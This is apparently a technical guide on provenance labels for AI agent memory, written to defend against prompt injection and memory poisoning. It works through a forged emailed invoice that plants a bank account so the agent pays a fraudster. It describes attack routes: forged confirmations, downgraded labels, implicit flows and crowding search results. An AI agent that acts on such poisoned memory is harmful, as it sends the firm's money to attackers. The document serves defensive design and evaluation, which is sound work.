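For a payment term that the firm's accountant entered, this gives min(1, 2) = 1. For a comments box that suppliers fill in through a web portal, it gives min(1, 0) = 0, though both values arrive in the same reply from the same system.

The harness cannot compute the second term from the tool call, because the call does not show who entered the data in the accounting system. Somebody has to declare it for each tool, and preferably for each field of the tool's output. Hu and colleagues avoid the question by giving all tool output the lowest level, which is a sensible starting point. A firm can raise the level of individual fields after checking who can write to them.

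### What a missing field should mean

Some entries will eventually have no label because of a bug, an import or an old version of the software. Xu and colleagues measured the effect of missing provenance in 726 scenarios based on recorded runs from AgentDojo, a public benchmark for prompt injection. Of these, 629 were attacks and 97 were tasks that the user had confirmed. They treated a missing source as "unknown", a missing confirmation as no confirmation, and a missing risk label as the most restrictive one. With 20% of the provenance missing, no attack succeeded, and 81% of the legitimate tasks still went through.

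Wrong labels instead let attacks through. When the experimenters forged confirmations at a rate of 10%, 8.8% of attacks succeeded, and when they downgraded 10% of the risk labels, 11.2% did. Missing labels therefore make the system less convenient and labels that overstate trust make it less secure, in both cases roughly in proportion to the number of faults.

Ouyang and Hou chose a riskier default. In their system, a scoring method, which can be a second model, rates how strongly each parent influenced a new note, and only parents above a threshold pass on their label. If no parent exceeds the threshold, the system labels the note trusted. They acknowledge that an attacker who suppresses the scores could exploit this, and that a deployment can switch the default to untrusted but would get more false alarms. When the scoring model times out, the software returns a low weight, which they describe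 as triggering safety. But under their stated rule, a low weight removes the parent from consideration, so an outage during a write could cause the system to label a note based on a forged invoice as trusted.

If 0 means trusted, as in Ouyang and Hou's format, a database column that defaults to zero marks every entry with a missing label as fully trusted. A builder can prevent this by giving "unknown" the lowest integrity value and rejecting writes that have no label. Lin and colleagues go further and require every write to be attributable to an authenticated source before the store accepts it. Where rejecting a write would lose useful notes, the store should at least keep "unknown" distinct from "untrusted". Both labels block a payment, but a sudden rise in unknown entries points to a fault in the pipeline, while a rise in untrusted entries may only mean that the agent has been reading more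 email.

### Labelling entries that predate the labels

A firm that adds labels to an existing store has thousands of unlabeled notes. If it kept the original conversations, it can use a model to predict the missing labels from them, an approach Zhan and colleagues tried on new memories. Some predictions will be wrong. Suppose a store has 10,000 notes, a fifth of them from tools, and the model labels one in forty of the tool notes as coming from the user. About 50 notes would then have the user's authority by mistake. Nobody would know which notes were mislabeled, and any of them might contain bank account details.

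Without the conversations, the model can judge a note's source only from its text, and consolidation has often already removed the source from that text. Xu and colleagues also tested this approach, classifying each memory by whether it looked like external content, user history or a confirmation, and authorising actions based on the result. A strict version refused every legitimate task, while a permissive one allowed 98.4% of the attacks.

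Old notes without conversations should therefore get "unknown". Where the conversations exist, predicted labels can help sort the notes so that the owner reviews the most likely and most valuable ones first. They may also support low-risk uses such as recalling a preferred airline. For payments, the gate should treat a predicted "user" label as untrusted until the user confirms the value again. The record has a label basis field so that the gate can tell predicted labels from assigned ones. This field is a simple version of what Wang and colleagues call provenance origin, a note of how each provenance record was produced.

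### What existing memory products store

Most builders will start with a memory product. According to the products' documentation in late 2026, they record some of these fields and leave the trust decision to the application.

Mem0 extracts short memories from conversations. According to *Add Memories*, the reference page for Mem0's write request, each message has the role of user, assistant or system. There is no tool role, so an application that stores an invoice has to send it under one of those three. The request has no field for a trust label, a source hash or parents, but it accepts free-form metadata, which Mem0 attaches to every memory it extracts from that request. The application should therefore send one request per channel, so that memories from the user's message and memories from the invoice don't get the same metadata. Mem0 also supports an expiry date, after which searches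 hide the memory by default although it remains stored. The caller can backdate the creation time, so an investigator should rely on a timestamp from the application's own log.

Zep records much more about lineage. It turns incoming messages, text and JSON documents, which it calls episodes, into a graph of entities and facts. Each episode has an id, a creation time and its content. According to Zep's *add data* reference page, it can also have a source description and up to ten metadata keys. Zep links every fact and entity to the episodes behind it. Merged entities keep the links of all the entities that went into them, according to a Zep blog post that also covers Graphiti, the company's open-source graph library.

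Zep combines the metadata of those episodes differently from a trust label. According to Zep's *Episode metadata projection*, a fact gets the union of its episodes' metadata, and a search filter matches if any single episode satisfies it. Zep links a fact both to episodes that confirm it and to episodes that invalidate it. Suppose the invoice produces a fact about the supplier's bank account, and an episode from the accounting system with the metadata `review_state=approved` later contradicts it. Under the documented rules, a filter for approved content would match the forged account because an approved document contradicted it. An application therefore has to check whether the fact is still valid and apply the least trusted value among its episodes.

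Zep's *Memory security best practices* makes the application responsible for the security boundary. It suggests recording a source, a source id and a review state, but warns that customers can write this metadata, so application code should derive any security label and never accept one from the model. It also advises taking sensitive values from an authenticated system of record instead of from memory. For the small firm, the payment tool would read the account number from the accounting system, so the forged note would not affect the payment. Where such a system exists, this is a better defence than any label. The guide and the metadata page disagree on whether metadata on chat messages reaches the derived facts, so a builder who relies on it should test it first.

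Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project* describes two kinds of memory in Claude Code, kept in separate files: instructions that people write, and "auto memory", notes that Claude writes for itself, including build commands and debugging insights. An instruction file applies to an organisation, a user or a project, depending on its location. The user must approve any file that a project's instruction file imports from outside the working directory, because other people may have committed to a shared project. These distinctions apply to whole files, so a note drawn from a user's correction and one drawn from an error message can sit in the same folder. Adding a label to the header of a rule file does not help, since Anthropic states that Claude Code reads only the `paths` field there and silently ignores any others. Claude treats both kinds of memory as context, and a team that wants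 to block an action has to write a hook, its own code that runs before a tool call.

Published comparisons give less information about Letta and LangMem. Hu and colleagues found none of the protections they compare in MemGPT, Letta's forerunner, judging from its original paper. LangMem's prompt tells the model to qualify reported information, so the source appears in the note's wording, where a gate cannot rely on it. Neither point shows which metadata fields current versions store. Anyone choosing between them should check whether the metadata reaches every derived memory and whether the agent's own tools can change it.

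### The supplier note's record

The table shows what the small firm's store would hold for the emailed invoice when it arrives and for the note the agent later writes. The ids, dates and scopes are examples.

| Field | Emailed invoice | Supplier note |
|---|---|---|
| Entry id | e-107 | n-412 |
| Writer | External | Agent |
| Source channel | Email tool | Consolidation |
| Source hash | SHA-256 of the invoice file | None; each parent has its own |
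| Context hash | None; no model wrote it | SHA-256 of the consolidator's prompt |
| Time | 7 September 2026, 09:14 | 7 September 2026, 09:31 |
| Integrity label | 0 | min(2, 1, 0) = 0 |
| Confidentiality label | 0 | max(0, 1, 0) = 1 |
| Label basis | Channel | Computed from parents |
| Parents | None | e-105 (user's message), e-106 (accounting system), e-107 (invoice) |
| Approvals | None | None |
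| Scope | Supplier tasks; no tools | Supplier tasks; no tools |
| Expiry | 7 September 2027 | 7 September 2027 |

When the user asks the agent to pay, the gate refuses because the record has an integrity label of 0, no approval and no permission to supply values to the payment tool. An investigator can then follow the parents field to e-107 and identify the file from the source hash. A single label covers the whole note, so the record also marks the supplier's name as untrusted, even though the user typed it.

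## Choosing what one label covers: an entry, a field or a claim

One label can cover a whole session or store, an entry, a field of a structured entry, or a claim, meaning a single statement inside free text. Labels on smaller pieces would keep a forged invoice from lowering the trust in the supplier's name, but the software would then have to know where each piece came from.

| One label covers | What the software must track | Cost | What it wrongly blocks | What it wrongly lets through |
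|---|---|---|---|---|
| Session or store | Every source the agent read | Almost none | Nearly everything, once one outside source appears | Nothing, if the list of sources is complete |
| Entry | Every source in the context when the model wrote the note | One label and one list of parents per note | Trusted facts that share a note with an untrusted one | Nothing, if the label combines all the sources |
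| Field | The source of each field | A fixed structure, plus copying code or extra model calls | Little | A field that a different source influenced |
| Claim | The sources that support each statement | Matching at every tool call | Actions whose support is unclear | A claim matched to the wrong source |

The main problem with labeling whole entries is that it blocks too much. Labeling fields or claims blocks less, but a mistake about their sources can give an attacker's content a trusted label.

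### The supplier note at each level

Suppose the firm's gate still requires an integrity of at least 1 for the recipient's account, and now also for the terms that set the due date. The gate should reject the forged account and accept the due date.

| One label covers | Name | Terms | Account | Pay the account | Set the due date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Session | 0 | 0 | 0 | Refused | Refused, wrongly |
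| Entry, lowest of all its sources | 0 | 0 | 0 | Refused | Refused, wrongly |
| Entry, level of the agent's user | 2 | 2 | 2 | Allowed, wrongly | Allowed |
| Field | 2 | 1 | 0 | Refused | Allowed |
| Claim, matched to the right sources | 2 | 1 | 0 | Refused | Allowed |

A session label affects more than the table shows, because it also marks every other note from that session as untrusted. Zou, Guo and colleagues (2026), who propose an operating system for agents in *AgentKernel*, call this approach sound but unusable. In their example, a session contains a user's preference, a private email and a web excerpt, and the combined label marks all three as both untrusted and secret. In the benchmark of Zhan and colleagues, conversation-wide labels did make memory useless.

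An entry label has the same problem on a smaller scale, and it also affects secrecy. The whole note is labelled internal because it contains the payment terms, so the agent cannot give a courier even the supplier's name.

In the third row, the store labels the note by its writer instead of its sources. The agent wrote the note while working for the user, so the note gets the user's level, and the payment goes to the forger.

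Field labels give the right result for both actions, as long as the gate's rules apply to individual arguments. In *SPA*, a design that checks an agent's whole plan before running it, Girrens and Wang (2026) set one minimum level for all of a tool's arguments. Under such a rule, the gate would refuse a payment to a trusted account if its reference line quoted the invoice number from the email. They suggest setting requirements for individual arguments as future work.

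The labels, label basis, parents and approvals can differ between the name and the account, so the store needs to record them for each field. The entry id, writer and time describe the whole note, so the store needs only one copy of each. In the supplier note, the name would have e-105 as its parent, the terms e-106 and the account e-107.

### When one model call fills several fields

These field labels are reliable only if each source affected just its own field. But a consolidator may well read the user's message, the accounting data and the invoice together and fill in all three fields in one call. Suppose the forged invoice also says that payment is now due on receipt. The model may write this into the terms field, and if the store always labels that field as coming from the accounting system, the forger's terms get an integrity of 1.

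*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes propagating labels through a language model as an open problem and says that, for now, one can only assume that a model's output has the labels of all its inputs. Each field in the supplier note would then get an integrity of 0 and a confidentiality of 1, the same as the label for the whole entry, so the firm's structured store would not give it more precise labels.

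There are two ways to get field labels that are sound:

- **Code copies the value.** The accounting system returns structured data, so a program can look up the supplier's id and copy the terms. The invoice has no effect on this.
- **A separate model call extracts the value.** The model sees only one source during the call, and the output takes that source's label. For the supplier note, this means up to three calls instead of one.

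A weaker option is to let the model fill in every value and then check that each one appears in its claimed source. This would catch "due on receipt", because the accounting system lists thirty days. It would miss a real value copied from the wrong record. For example, the invoice might lead the model to copy the account number of a different supplier that the forger controls. If that supplier is also in the accounting system, the number would pass the check. The code therefore has to check the supplier and the account as a pair and take the supplier's identity from the user's request.

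Researchers call it an implicit flow when untrusted data affects which value or step the software picks without being copied into the result. Girrens and Wang deal with one form of it. If untrusted data decides whether or how often a step in the plan runs, the step inherits that data's label.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* lists three research directions that might give narrower labels to the output of a mixed call: estimating how much information each input contributed instead of using fixed labels, removing or changing an input and measuring the effect, and analysing the model's internals. A builder can already do a simple version of the removal test by rerunning the extraction without the invoice and keeping the second result, whether or not the two agree. The second result is free of the invoice's influence because the invoice was not in the context.

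### Labels on single values within one run

Some defences that protect an agent during a single task already label individual values. For example, if a tool result would make the label on the model's context more restrictive, Costa and colleagues' planner, Fides, can store the data in a variable outside the context. The model sees only the variable's name, but can pass the variable to another tool. Before that call runs, the software looks up the value and its label and checks the label against the policy.

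In a run that pays the supplier, the model would see a name such as `invoice_1` instead of the invoice's text, so it would not see any instructions hidden there. If it tried to pay the account in that variable, the gate would block the payment because the variable's integrity is 0. The gate would allow the due date, which would come from a different variable.

Sometimes the agent has to know what a variable contains before it can continue, for example when the user asks it to complete the tasks on a to-do list. Fides can then pass the variable to a second, quarantined model that has no tools and must answer in a fixed format. The label also records the type of the answer, so a policy can relax the restrictions for narrow types such as yes or no, which leave an attacker little room. A fixed format keeps out hidden instructions, but it does not make the answer more trustworthy, because a forged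 account number has the same format as a real one.

Costa and colleagues tested Fides on AgentDojo, and it stopped every attack once they had set appropriate policies. With policies enforced, it completed 8% more tasks on average than a basic planner when both used GPT-4o, and 16% more with o1. With the policy checks switched off, Fides completed 6.3% fewer tasks than the basic planner because it had to work with hidden variables. GPT-4o and o1 are both from 2024, so the figures may differ for current models.

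CaMeL, another design from 2025, attaches "capabilities" to each value. Girrens and Wang describe these as records of where the value came from and who may receive it. One model turns the user's request into a program and never sees the values the program handles, while a quarantined model reads the untrusted text. Each tool has its own policy, which could require that a payment account come from the user or the accounting system. This is more precise than a ranking of trust levels, because a policy can accept one tool and reject another that has the same level. But the protection depends on someone writing every tool's policy correctly.

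### When the value has to survive storage

Fides erases its labels at the end of each run, as Ouyang and Hou point out. If the agent saves the account number to memory and loads it weeks later, the new run has to get the number's label from the memory store. Ouyang and Hou suggest running Fides on top of a store that keeps provenance, such as their own.

A variable's name no longer identifies its value in the next run, so each saved value needs a permanent id. The store has to write the value and its label in one operation, because a crash between separate writes could leave the value without a label. The agent must also be able to find a saved value without reading it, since reading it would expose the model to any instructions it contains.

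Girrens and Wang address this by saving each result as a value, a label, and a description of the result's format, its purpose and the request that produced it. The model that plans a later task sees only the descriptions. It writes the purpose before any tool runs, so text in a web page or an email cannot change it. When the plan needs the value, the software loads it with its original label.

The test used 97 AgentDojo tasks, each split into several successive requests. With the label checks on, later plans retrieved the right earlier result in 89.9% of cases where one had been saved. But the checks also cut the share of tasks completed from 62.5% to 35.3%, because about 45% of runs ended in a refusal before any tool was called.

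Some of this loss may come from coarse labels. SPA gives each saved result a single label, and any field taken from the result gets that label. Girrens and Wang name field labels as one way to recover utility. These would help with an accounting record that mixes the accountant's entries with comments from suppliers. Field labels would not help when the task needs the untrusted value itself, as when a user asks the agent to pay an invoice that arrived by email. Girrens and Wang attribute the loss mainly to plans that pass untrusted tool output to a sensitive action, so finer labels would probably recover only part of it.

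NeuroTaint, the system presented in *Ghost in the Agent* (2026), instead records how content moves through tool calls and memory, and restores that lineage when the agent retrieves the content. On a benchmark of 400 scenarios built for the paper, it detected flows from a source to a sensitive action with an F1 score (combining precision and recall) of 0.928, compared with 0.522 for Fides. Its recall was 0.935, so it missed about one flow in fifteen. That miss rate is acceptable for an audit after the fact, which is how the paper tested it, but too high for a check that must block unsafe payments.

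### Mixing units in one system

A store can use different units in different places. *TaintDroid* (Enck, Gilbert and colleagues, 2010) used four different units to track private data, such as a phone's location, through Android apps.

| Part of the phone | One label covers | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Code inside an app | A variable | The interpreter runs each operation, so it can update labels as it goes |
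| Communication between apps | A message | A single label per message keeps communication fast |
| System libraries in native code | A method call | The library runs unmodified, and TaintDroid labels the result on return |
| Permanent storage | A file | Saved data keeps its markings |

This combination added about 14% to processing time in a processor-heavy test and 4.4% to memory use, while tracking 32 kinds of marking at once. Earlier systems that tracked every machine instruction slowed programs by a factor of 2 to 20.

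Labels on the coarser units are somewhat less accurate. According to MIT CSAIL's lecture notes *Taint tracking*, TaintDroid gives each message the labels of all its parts, and anything an app extracts from the message gets all of those labels. Each file also has one label. If an app saved the user's location and a game score in the same file, TaintDroid would later treat the score as location data.

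Agent software cannot follow data through a language model, just as TaintDroid cannot follow data through a native library, so both have to label the result afterwards. The behavior of the system libraries was known, so it was possible to work out which inputs affected the result. Nobody can do this reliably for a language model, so its output needs the labels of everything the model read.

An agent can label stored data more finely than TaintDroid, which keeps one label per file. A supplier record has only a few short fields, and a label for each adds a few bytes. But an agent that keeps its notes in plain text files is also limited to one label per file, unless the harness maintains a separate index.

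### Claims inside free text

Many notes are sentences with no fields. The memory firewall of Xu and colleagues has a rule for these, which applies to each claim that links part of a note to an argument of a tool call, such as an account, a web address or a recipient:

authority(claim) ≤ min { authority(source) : source supports the claim }

Only a recorded approval for the same user, target, kind of action and scope can lift this limit. If the supplier note gives both the terms and the account in a single sentence, the terms can have at most the authority of the accounting system, and the account at most that of the invoice.

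To apply the rule, the gate has to find out which memories support a proposed action. Xu and colleagues use fixed code for this, with no language model:

1. If the tool call cites the ids of particular memories, those memories are the support.
2. Otherwise, the code converts the call's arguments to a standard form and looks for the same account, address or file in the metadata of the memories. An exact identifier takes precedence over an alias, and an alias counts only if the platform maps it to a known target.
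3. If several memories match the same target, all of them count as support, and the least trusted one decides.
4. If the match is partial, ambiguous or missing, every memory retrieved for the task counts as support, and again the least trusted one decides.

If the agent shortens the account number to its last four digits, the match is only partial. A single retrieved note from a web page is then enough to stop the payment, unless the platform has recorded a confirmation for that exact account.

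Xu and colleagues tested the matching on five awkward situations, such as aliases, partial matches and missing ids, with ten attacks and ten legitimate actions in each. The gate stopped every attack and allowed every legitimate action. However, each legitimate action had a recorded confirmation for the same target, which settles any doubt about the match. The test therefore doesn't measure how often the gate would refuse ordinary tool calls because their matches are ambiguous.

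Step 1 also looks risky as written. If the model supplies the ids, injected text could make it cite a note from the user for an argument that came from somewhere else. A payment would still need confirmation, but navigation requires only the user-history level. A builder can prevent these false citations by accepting a cited id only if that memory contains the argument.

The rule also covers only claims that become tool-call arguments. If the agent reads on a supplier's website that the supplier is reliable and remembers this, it may skip a check before paying. The claim then influences the payment without appearing in the tool call, so the gate has nothing to match.

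### When two sources make the same claim

If a claim takes the label of its least trusted supporting source, a source that agrees with the claim can lower its label. When the forged invoice repeats the correct thirty-day terms, it becomes one of the sources that support them, and their authority falls to the invoice's level. Anyone who can email the firm could lower the label of a true fact this way.

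Zou and colleagues' system splits the conversation into segments with known origins and works out which segments support each memory. It then looks for the least restrictive label whose segments still support the memory, allowing a small loss of usefulness up to a set limit. For example, if the accounting system alone supports a memory of thirty-day terms, that memory would keep the accounting system's label.

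This search can return more than one label. Suppose a trusted private email and a public web page both give a supplier's opening hours. The label from the email would be trusted and secret, and the label from the web page would be untrusted and public, so neither is less restrictive overall. Zou and colleagues keep both. In principle, the agent could then use the email's label to plan a delivery and the web page's label to publish the hours.

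The weakness of this method is that somebody or something has to decide which segments support which memory. An attacker may write content that blurs the boundaries between segments, and a memory could then get too trusted a label, as Zou and colleagues acknowledge. A session label does not have this problem. Zou and colleagues accept the risk because a separate part of their system limits which files and network addresses each tool can reach. Those limits would not help the small firm, because a payment to the forger uses the same bank connection as a payment to the real supplier.

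When the terms are important, code can reread them from the accounting system, as Zep's security guide advises for sensitive values. The number of emails that repeat the terms then doesn't matter.

### One fact per entry

If an agent stores each fact as its own entry, each entry's label covers one claim, and there is no need to match labels to claims. The agent has to separate the facts as it writes the memories, with one source in its context at a time. If a model splits a finished note instead, every fact inherits the label of the whole note, because the model read all of it.

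Each fact also has to make sense alone. "Thirty days" is useless without the supplier's name, so the entry has to combine a name from the user with payment terms from the accounting system. The entry's claim is that the two belong together, so it should have the label of the source that linked them. For the bank account, that source is the invoice, even though the user typed the supplier's name.

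The main drawback of splitting notes into short facts is that the facts take up more places in the search results. If each note becomes three facts, an agent that used to load ten notes would have to load thirty facts to get the same content.

Xu and colleagues did not test splitting, but one of their experiments shows what can happen when more entries compete for the same places in the search results. They added 20 distracting memories to each of their 726 scenarios. The search found the confirmed memory that a legitimate action needed in 79.4% of cases when it returned ten memories, and in 99.0% when it returned twenty. Legitimate actions succeeded at the same rates and no attack succeeded with either setting, so a missed memory led to a refusal.

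A store can reduce this overhead by giving related facts a shared group id. The search then ranks whole groups and loads every fact in the groups it selects, each with its own label. Such a group is much like a structured entry with a label for each field, so a builder who already knows which facts belong together may as well use fields from the start.

### Which unit to choose

A label should cover the smallest unit for which the software can list every source that might have influenced it. If the software cannot list every source for a single claim, for example, the label should cover the field or entry that contains the claim.

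Applied to an agent's memory, this leads to different units for different content:

- **Fields** suit the values that a gate checks, such as accounts, amounts, recipients and file paths. Code should copy each value, or a model should extract it with only one source in the context.
- **Entries** suit everything else that the model writes. The label combines the labels of everything in the context at the time, and processing one source at a time keeps an untrusted web page from lowering the label on a user's preferences.
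- **Claims** suit existing stores full of free text that nobody can restructure. The gate should use the match only to refuse an action or ask the user, because a wrong match could otherwise give an attacker's value a higher level.
- **Sessions** are the fallback when the harness has no record of what the model had read, for example after a compaction step that lost the message roles.

The small firm can start from the payment tool, which takes a recipient, an account, an amount and a due date. The user supplies the amount with each request, so the supplier record needs labelled fields for the name, the account and the terms. Remarks about the supplier can go in a separate entry with one label.

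## Combining labels when several memories are retrieved together

An agent usually searches its memory store once and loads the best five to twenty matches together. The model reads all of them before it proposes a tool call, so the gate has to evaluate that call using the labels of several entries.

### The rule for a retrieved set

Girrens and Wang write the combining rule as one operation on pairs. If two entries have the confidentiality and integrity labels (c₁, i₁) and (c₂, i₂), the combined label is

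(c₁, i₁) ⊔ (c₂, i₂) = (max(c₁, c₂), min(i₁, i₂))

Taking the maximum or minimum works for labels ordered on a line. Where labels branch, a join replaces the maximum and a meet replaces the minimum. Order and repetition don't affect the result, so the harness can keep one running label and update it as each entry enters the context. The running label should start from the label on the user's request, as it does in Girrens and Wang's system. If integrity starts at zero instead, it stays at zero whatever the search returns.

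Suppose the user asks the small firm's agent to pay a supplier and to tell a courier when the supplier's warehouse is open. The search returns three entries.

| Content | Source | Integrity | Confidentiality |
|---|---|---|---|
| The request | User | 2 | 0 |
| The firm pays suppliers on the last Friday of the month | User | 2 | 1 |
| Supplier's bank account | Accounting system | 1 | 0 |
| Warehouse opening hours | Supplier's website | 0 | 0 |
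| Whole context | All of the above | min(2, 2, 1, 0) = 0 | max(0, 1, 0, 0) = 1 |

If the gate applies the last row to everything the agent does, it blocks both actions. It blocks the payment because the opening hours came from a website, even though the account came from the accounting system. It blocks the email to the courier because the firm's payment schedule is internal, even though the opening hours are public.

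In the basic planner that Costa and colleagues describe, each new message updates the label on the whole conversation, and the next tool call gets that label on the tool's name and every argument. The name needs a label because injected text can influence which tool the model picks. The label never becomes less restrictive during a run, so having read the opening hours would still block a payment that the user requests an hour later in the same session.

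### How often an untrusted entry turns up

If a share p of the entries is untrusted and a search draws k entries independently, the chance that at least one drawn entry is untrusted is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

| Untrusted share of the store | 5 entries | 10 entries | 20 entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 10% | 18% |
| 5% | 23% | 40% | 64% |
| 20% | 67% | 89% | 99% |

If 5% of stored entries are untrusted, a session with three searches that each return ten entries has a 79% chance of loading at least one untrusted entry. If another 10% are internal, a single search for ten entries has a 25% chance of returning both an untrusted and an internal entry, which leaves the agent unable to make payments or write to outsiders.

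Real searches rank entries by how well they match the request, so the results aren't independent draws. Entries on one topic often come from one source, so untrusted entries tend to be retrieved together. If ten results consisted of two groups of five, each from a single source, the chance of retrieving at least one untrusted entry would be 1 − 0.95² ≈ 10% instead of 40%. The share of all searches that return an untrusted entry may therefore be lower than the table suggests.

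Searches return outside content more often than average in the tasks that matter most. For example, a search about a supplier returns notes from the supplier's emails and website. If 40% of the notes about suppliers come from outside, ten results include at least one such note 99% of the time, even though outside content makes up only 5% of the whole store. An attacker can raise this rate by writing text that closely matches a likely request. Under a whole-context label, one such note would stop a genuine payment, so an outsider could block the firm's payments without stealing anything.

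A builder can replay past requests against the store and measure, for each tool, what share of searches return an untrusted entry. Where that share is high, a blanket label will block most of the useful work, as it did for Zhan and colleagues.

### Ways to avoid a single label

The table applies the four main alternatives to the payment and the courier email, assuming that the email tool accepts untrusted text but no internal content.

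| How the software treats the entries | Payment to the account on file | Email with the opening hours |
|---|---|---|
| One label for the whole context | Refused, wrongly | Refused, wrongly |
| A label for each argument, based on the entries it came from | Allowed | Allowed only if the message copies the hours |
| Values in variables, with labels computed over a plan | Allowed | Allowed |
| A search limited to entries that suit the action | Allowed | Allowed, after a separate search |
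| A separate model call for untrusted entries | Allowed | Refused, because the main model has read the payment schedule |

#### A label for each argument

Zou and colleagues' design keeps a separate label on every memory item. It also gives preference in searches to entries with a trusted origin, attaches warnings to contaminated ones, and marks everything from memory as data that the model must not treat as instructions. They have not yet published measurements. Item labels are also not enough for the gate, which must still identify which items a particular argument came from.

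Code can match each argument to the entries that contain it, as in the memory firewall. The gate then combines only the labels of those entries and compares the result with the level the argument requires.

In the example, the account matches only the entry from the accounting system, so it has an integrity of 1 and the payment goes through. The courier email is harder to label because its label depends on how the message is written. If the message only copies the opening hours, its text is public. If the model composes the message freely after reading the payment schedule, the schedule may have influenced the wording, so the sound label is internal again.

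Three designs show how to handle arguments that have no clear source. *The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security* (2026) presents PACT, a monitor that checks each argument against requirements specific to its role. *Agent-Sentry* (2026) describes a system that records the set of sources behind each argument and treats any source it cannot identify as hostile. It also measures the longest chain of untrusted lookups behind a value, such as a search result that supplied the address of a second web page. In *ARGUS* (2026), a small sub-agent traces each argument through a graph of everything the agent has read and done. If it finds no supporting text, the system treats the argument as suspect. That default is safe, but the sub-agent can still accept the wrong text as support.

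Matching arguments to entries also misses implicit flows. *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (2026) borrows a distinction from database research between where-provenance, the place a value came from, and why-provenance, the records needed to justify the result. Suppose the accounting system lists two accounts for a supplier, and the agent pays the second because of a claim in an email that the supplier now uses it. The account number's where-provenance is the accounting system, so the gate approves the payment, but its why-provenance includes the email. A false email can therefore redirect payments, though only to accounts the firm already has on file. To prevent this, the firm has to let code or the user choose the account.

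#### Labels over a plan

Girrens and Wang's system, SPA, loads entries into variables, and the model that plans the task never sees the values. The plan for the example might be:

1. Load the bank account into *x*.
2. Load the opening hours into *y*.
3. Pay the account in *x*.
4. Email *y* to the courier.

Before any step runs, code computes a label for each one. This label combines the labels of the variables the step uses with the labels of the conditions under which it runs. The conditions start with the label on the user's request, which is (0, 2) in the order confidentiality, integrity. The opening hours do not affect the payment's label, which is (0, 1) because the payment uses *x*, labeled (0, 1). The payment therefore passes.

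SPA's rule for implicit flows changes the result if the plan includes the condition "if *y* says the warehouse has closed down, postpone the payment". It isn't known in advance which branch will run, so the checker gives both an integrity of 0 and refuses the payment in either one. Any entry the plan loads inside a branch also takes the branch's label, even if the entry is trusted.

SPA labels a tool's output by combining the labels of its arguments with a fixed label for that tool, because a lookup in the accounting system, for example, may return internal data even when its arguments are public.

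On AgentDojo, with GPT-5.4 nano as the model, label checks reduced the share of completed tasks from 53.0% to 29.0%. Attack success was only 0.4% before the checks and fell to zero over 949 attack runs. On the version with several successive requests, it fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Most of the protection in these tests therefore came from hiding tool results from the planner. The tests provide little evidence about what labels add when someone poisons the memory store, because, as Girrens and Wang point out, the attack they used targets fresh tool output and only weakly tests delayed poisoning.

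One likely cause of the refusals is that SPA hides the labels from the planner along with the values. If the store holds both a trusted and an untrusted copy of an account, the planner can't prefer the trusted one. A rejected plan also ends the request, because Girrens and Wang don't want repeated attempts to get past the checker. Showing the planner the integrity labels might prevent some of these refusals, but they have not tested this.

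#### A search limited by label

The simplest alternative is to leave unsuitable entries out of the search. The harness filters entries by the requirements of the tool that the task will use. For example, a payment would require integrity of at least 1, and an email to an outsider would require confidentiality of 0. Because every retrieved entry meets the tool's requirements, the combined label does too.

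The filter for untrusted entries has to run before the ranking. If the search finds the ten best matches and then discards the untrusted ones, an attacker who fills eight of the ten places leaves the agent with two entries. Filtering first prevents untrusted entries from taking any of the places.

The filter also removes useful warnings. For example, an email saying that a supplier has gone bankrupt is a good reason to ask the user before paying, even though it is a poor reason to send money somewhere. A separate search can look for such warnings, and a gate can let untrusted entries stop or delay an action without letting them supply any of its arguments.

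The harness may be unable to determine at the start which tools a task will need. For example, an agent that summarises correspondence and then makes a payment has loaded untrusted text before it reaches the payment. The payment step then needs a fresh context with its own filtered search, and the agent should pass only the user's request into that context.

#### A separate call for untrusted entries

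If the task needs untrusted entries, the harness can split the search results. The main model reads the trusted ones, while a quarantined model, like the one in Fides, reads the rest and answers a specific question, such as what the opening hours are on Friday.

The answer is still untrusted, so if the main model reads it, the model's context must be labeled untrusted too, and the firm has gained nothing. The harness therefore has to keep the answer in a variable and pass it directly to the tool that needs it.

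Calling the quarantined model separately for each untrusted entry is safer than giving it all of them in one call, because a hostile entry in a shared call can change what the model extracts from the others. Eight untrusted entries then need eight calls, but the calls can run at the same time and a small model may be enough.

### Storing a level or a set of origins

When the agent writes a new note from the retrieved entries, the store has to record the result of the combination. It can store only the final level, or it can store the set of sources that contributed. PACT keeps both, together with a list of obligations, meaning checks that are still outstanding:

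merge(⟨O₁, τ₁, B₁⟩, ⟨O₂, τ₂, B₂⟩) = ⟨O₁ ∪ O₂, min(τ₁, τ₂), B₁ ∪ B₂⟩

O is the set of origins, τ is the trust level and B is the set of obligations. Ordinary processing cannot raise the trust level or remove an origin or obligation.

Storing the set of sources lets the firm update a note's level when it changes its mind about a source. Suppose a note draws on the accounting system (level 1) and a supplier portal (level 0), so its level is 0. Later the firm checks who can write to the portal and raises it to 1. The gate can then use the set to recompute the note's level as min(1, 1) = 1. If only the number had been stored, the note would stay at 0 because nobody could tell which source had made it 0.

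Lowering an origin's trust level is more dangerous than raising it. If the firm learns that suppliers can edit their own records in the accounting system and lowers that system's level from 1 to 0, every note from it stored with a 1 is now trusted too much. The gate can avoid this by looking up each origin's current level when the agent acts and treating the stored level as a cache.

An origin should also identify the version of the source. *Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026), a runtime for long-running agents, stores references to fixed versions of objects and files beside the labels. If someone edits a supplier's record after the agent has written a note from it, the reference still leads to the text the agent used.

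The drawback is that the sets can get large. A note made from ten entries, each with five different origins, can have fifty origins. At 16 bytes per id, that is 800 bytes, which may well be more than the note itself, and the set keeps growing as the agent writes notes from notes. Larger sets also slow down checking, since the time PACT takes for a tool call rises in proportion to their sizes.

A practical compromise is to store one bit for each kind of source, such as user, accounting system, email or web. Thirty-two kinds fit in 4 bytes. The gate can compute a level immediately from the bits, and an investigator who needs the exact documents can follow the parent links. However, the firm cannot change the level of one particular website without following those links.

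### When untrusted sources agree

If two untrusted entries give the same bank account, the rule still yields min(0, 0) = 0. This can seem too strict, because two sources that agree are often better evidence than one.

Two memories that agree are better evidence than one only if their sources are independent. Suppose an account is initially as likely to be genuine as not, and a source is nine times as likely to name the account if it is genuine as if it is not. One source raises the probability that the account is genuine to 90%. A second, independent source raises it to 81/82, about 99%. If the second source copied the first, the probability stays at 90%. A second email from the same forger also adds nothing, because the forger would have sent it anyway.

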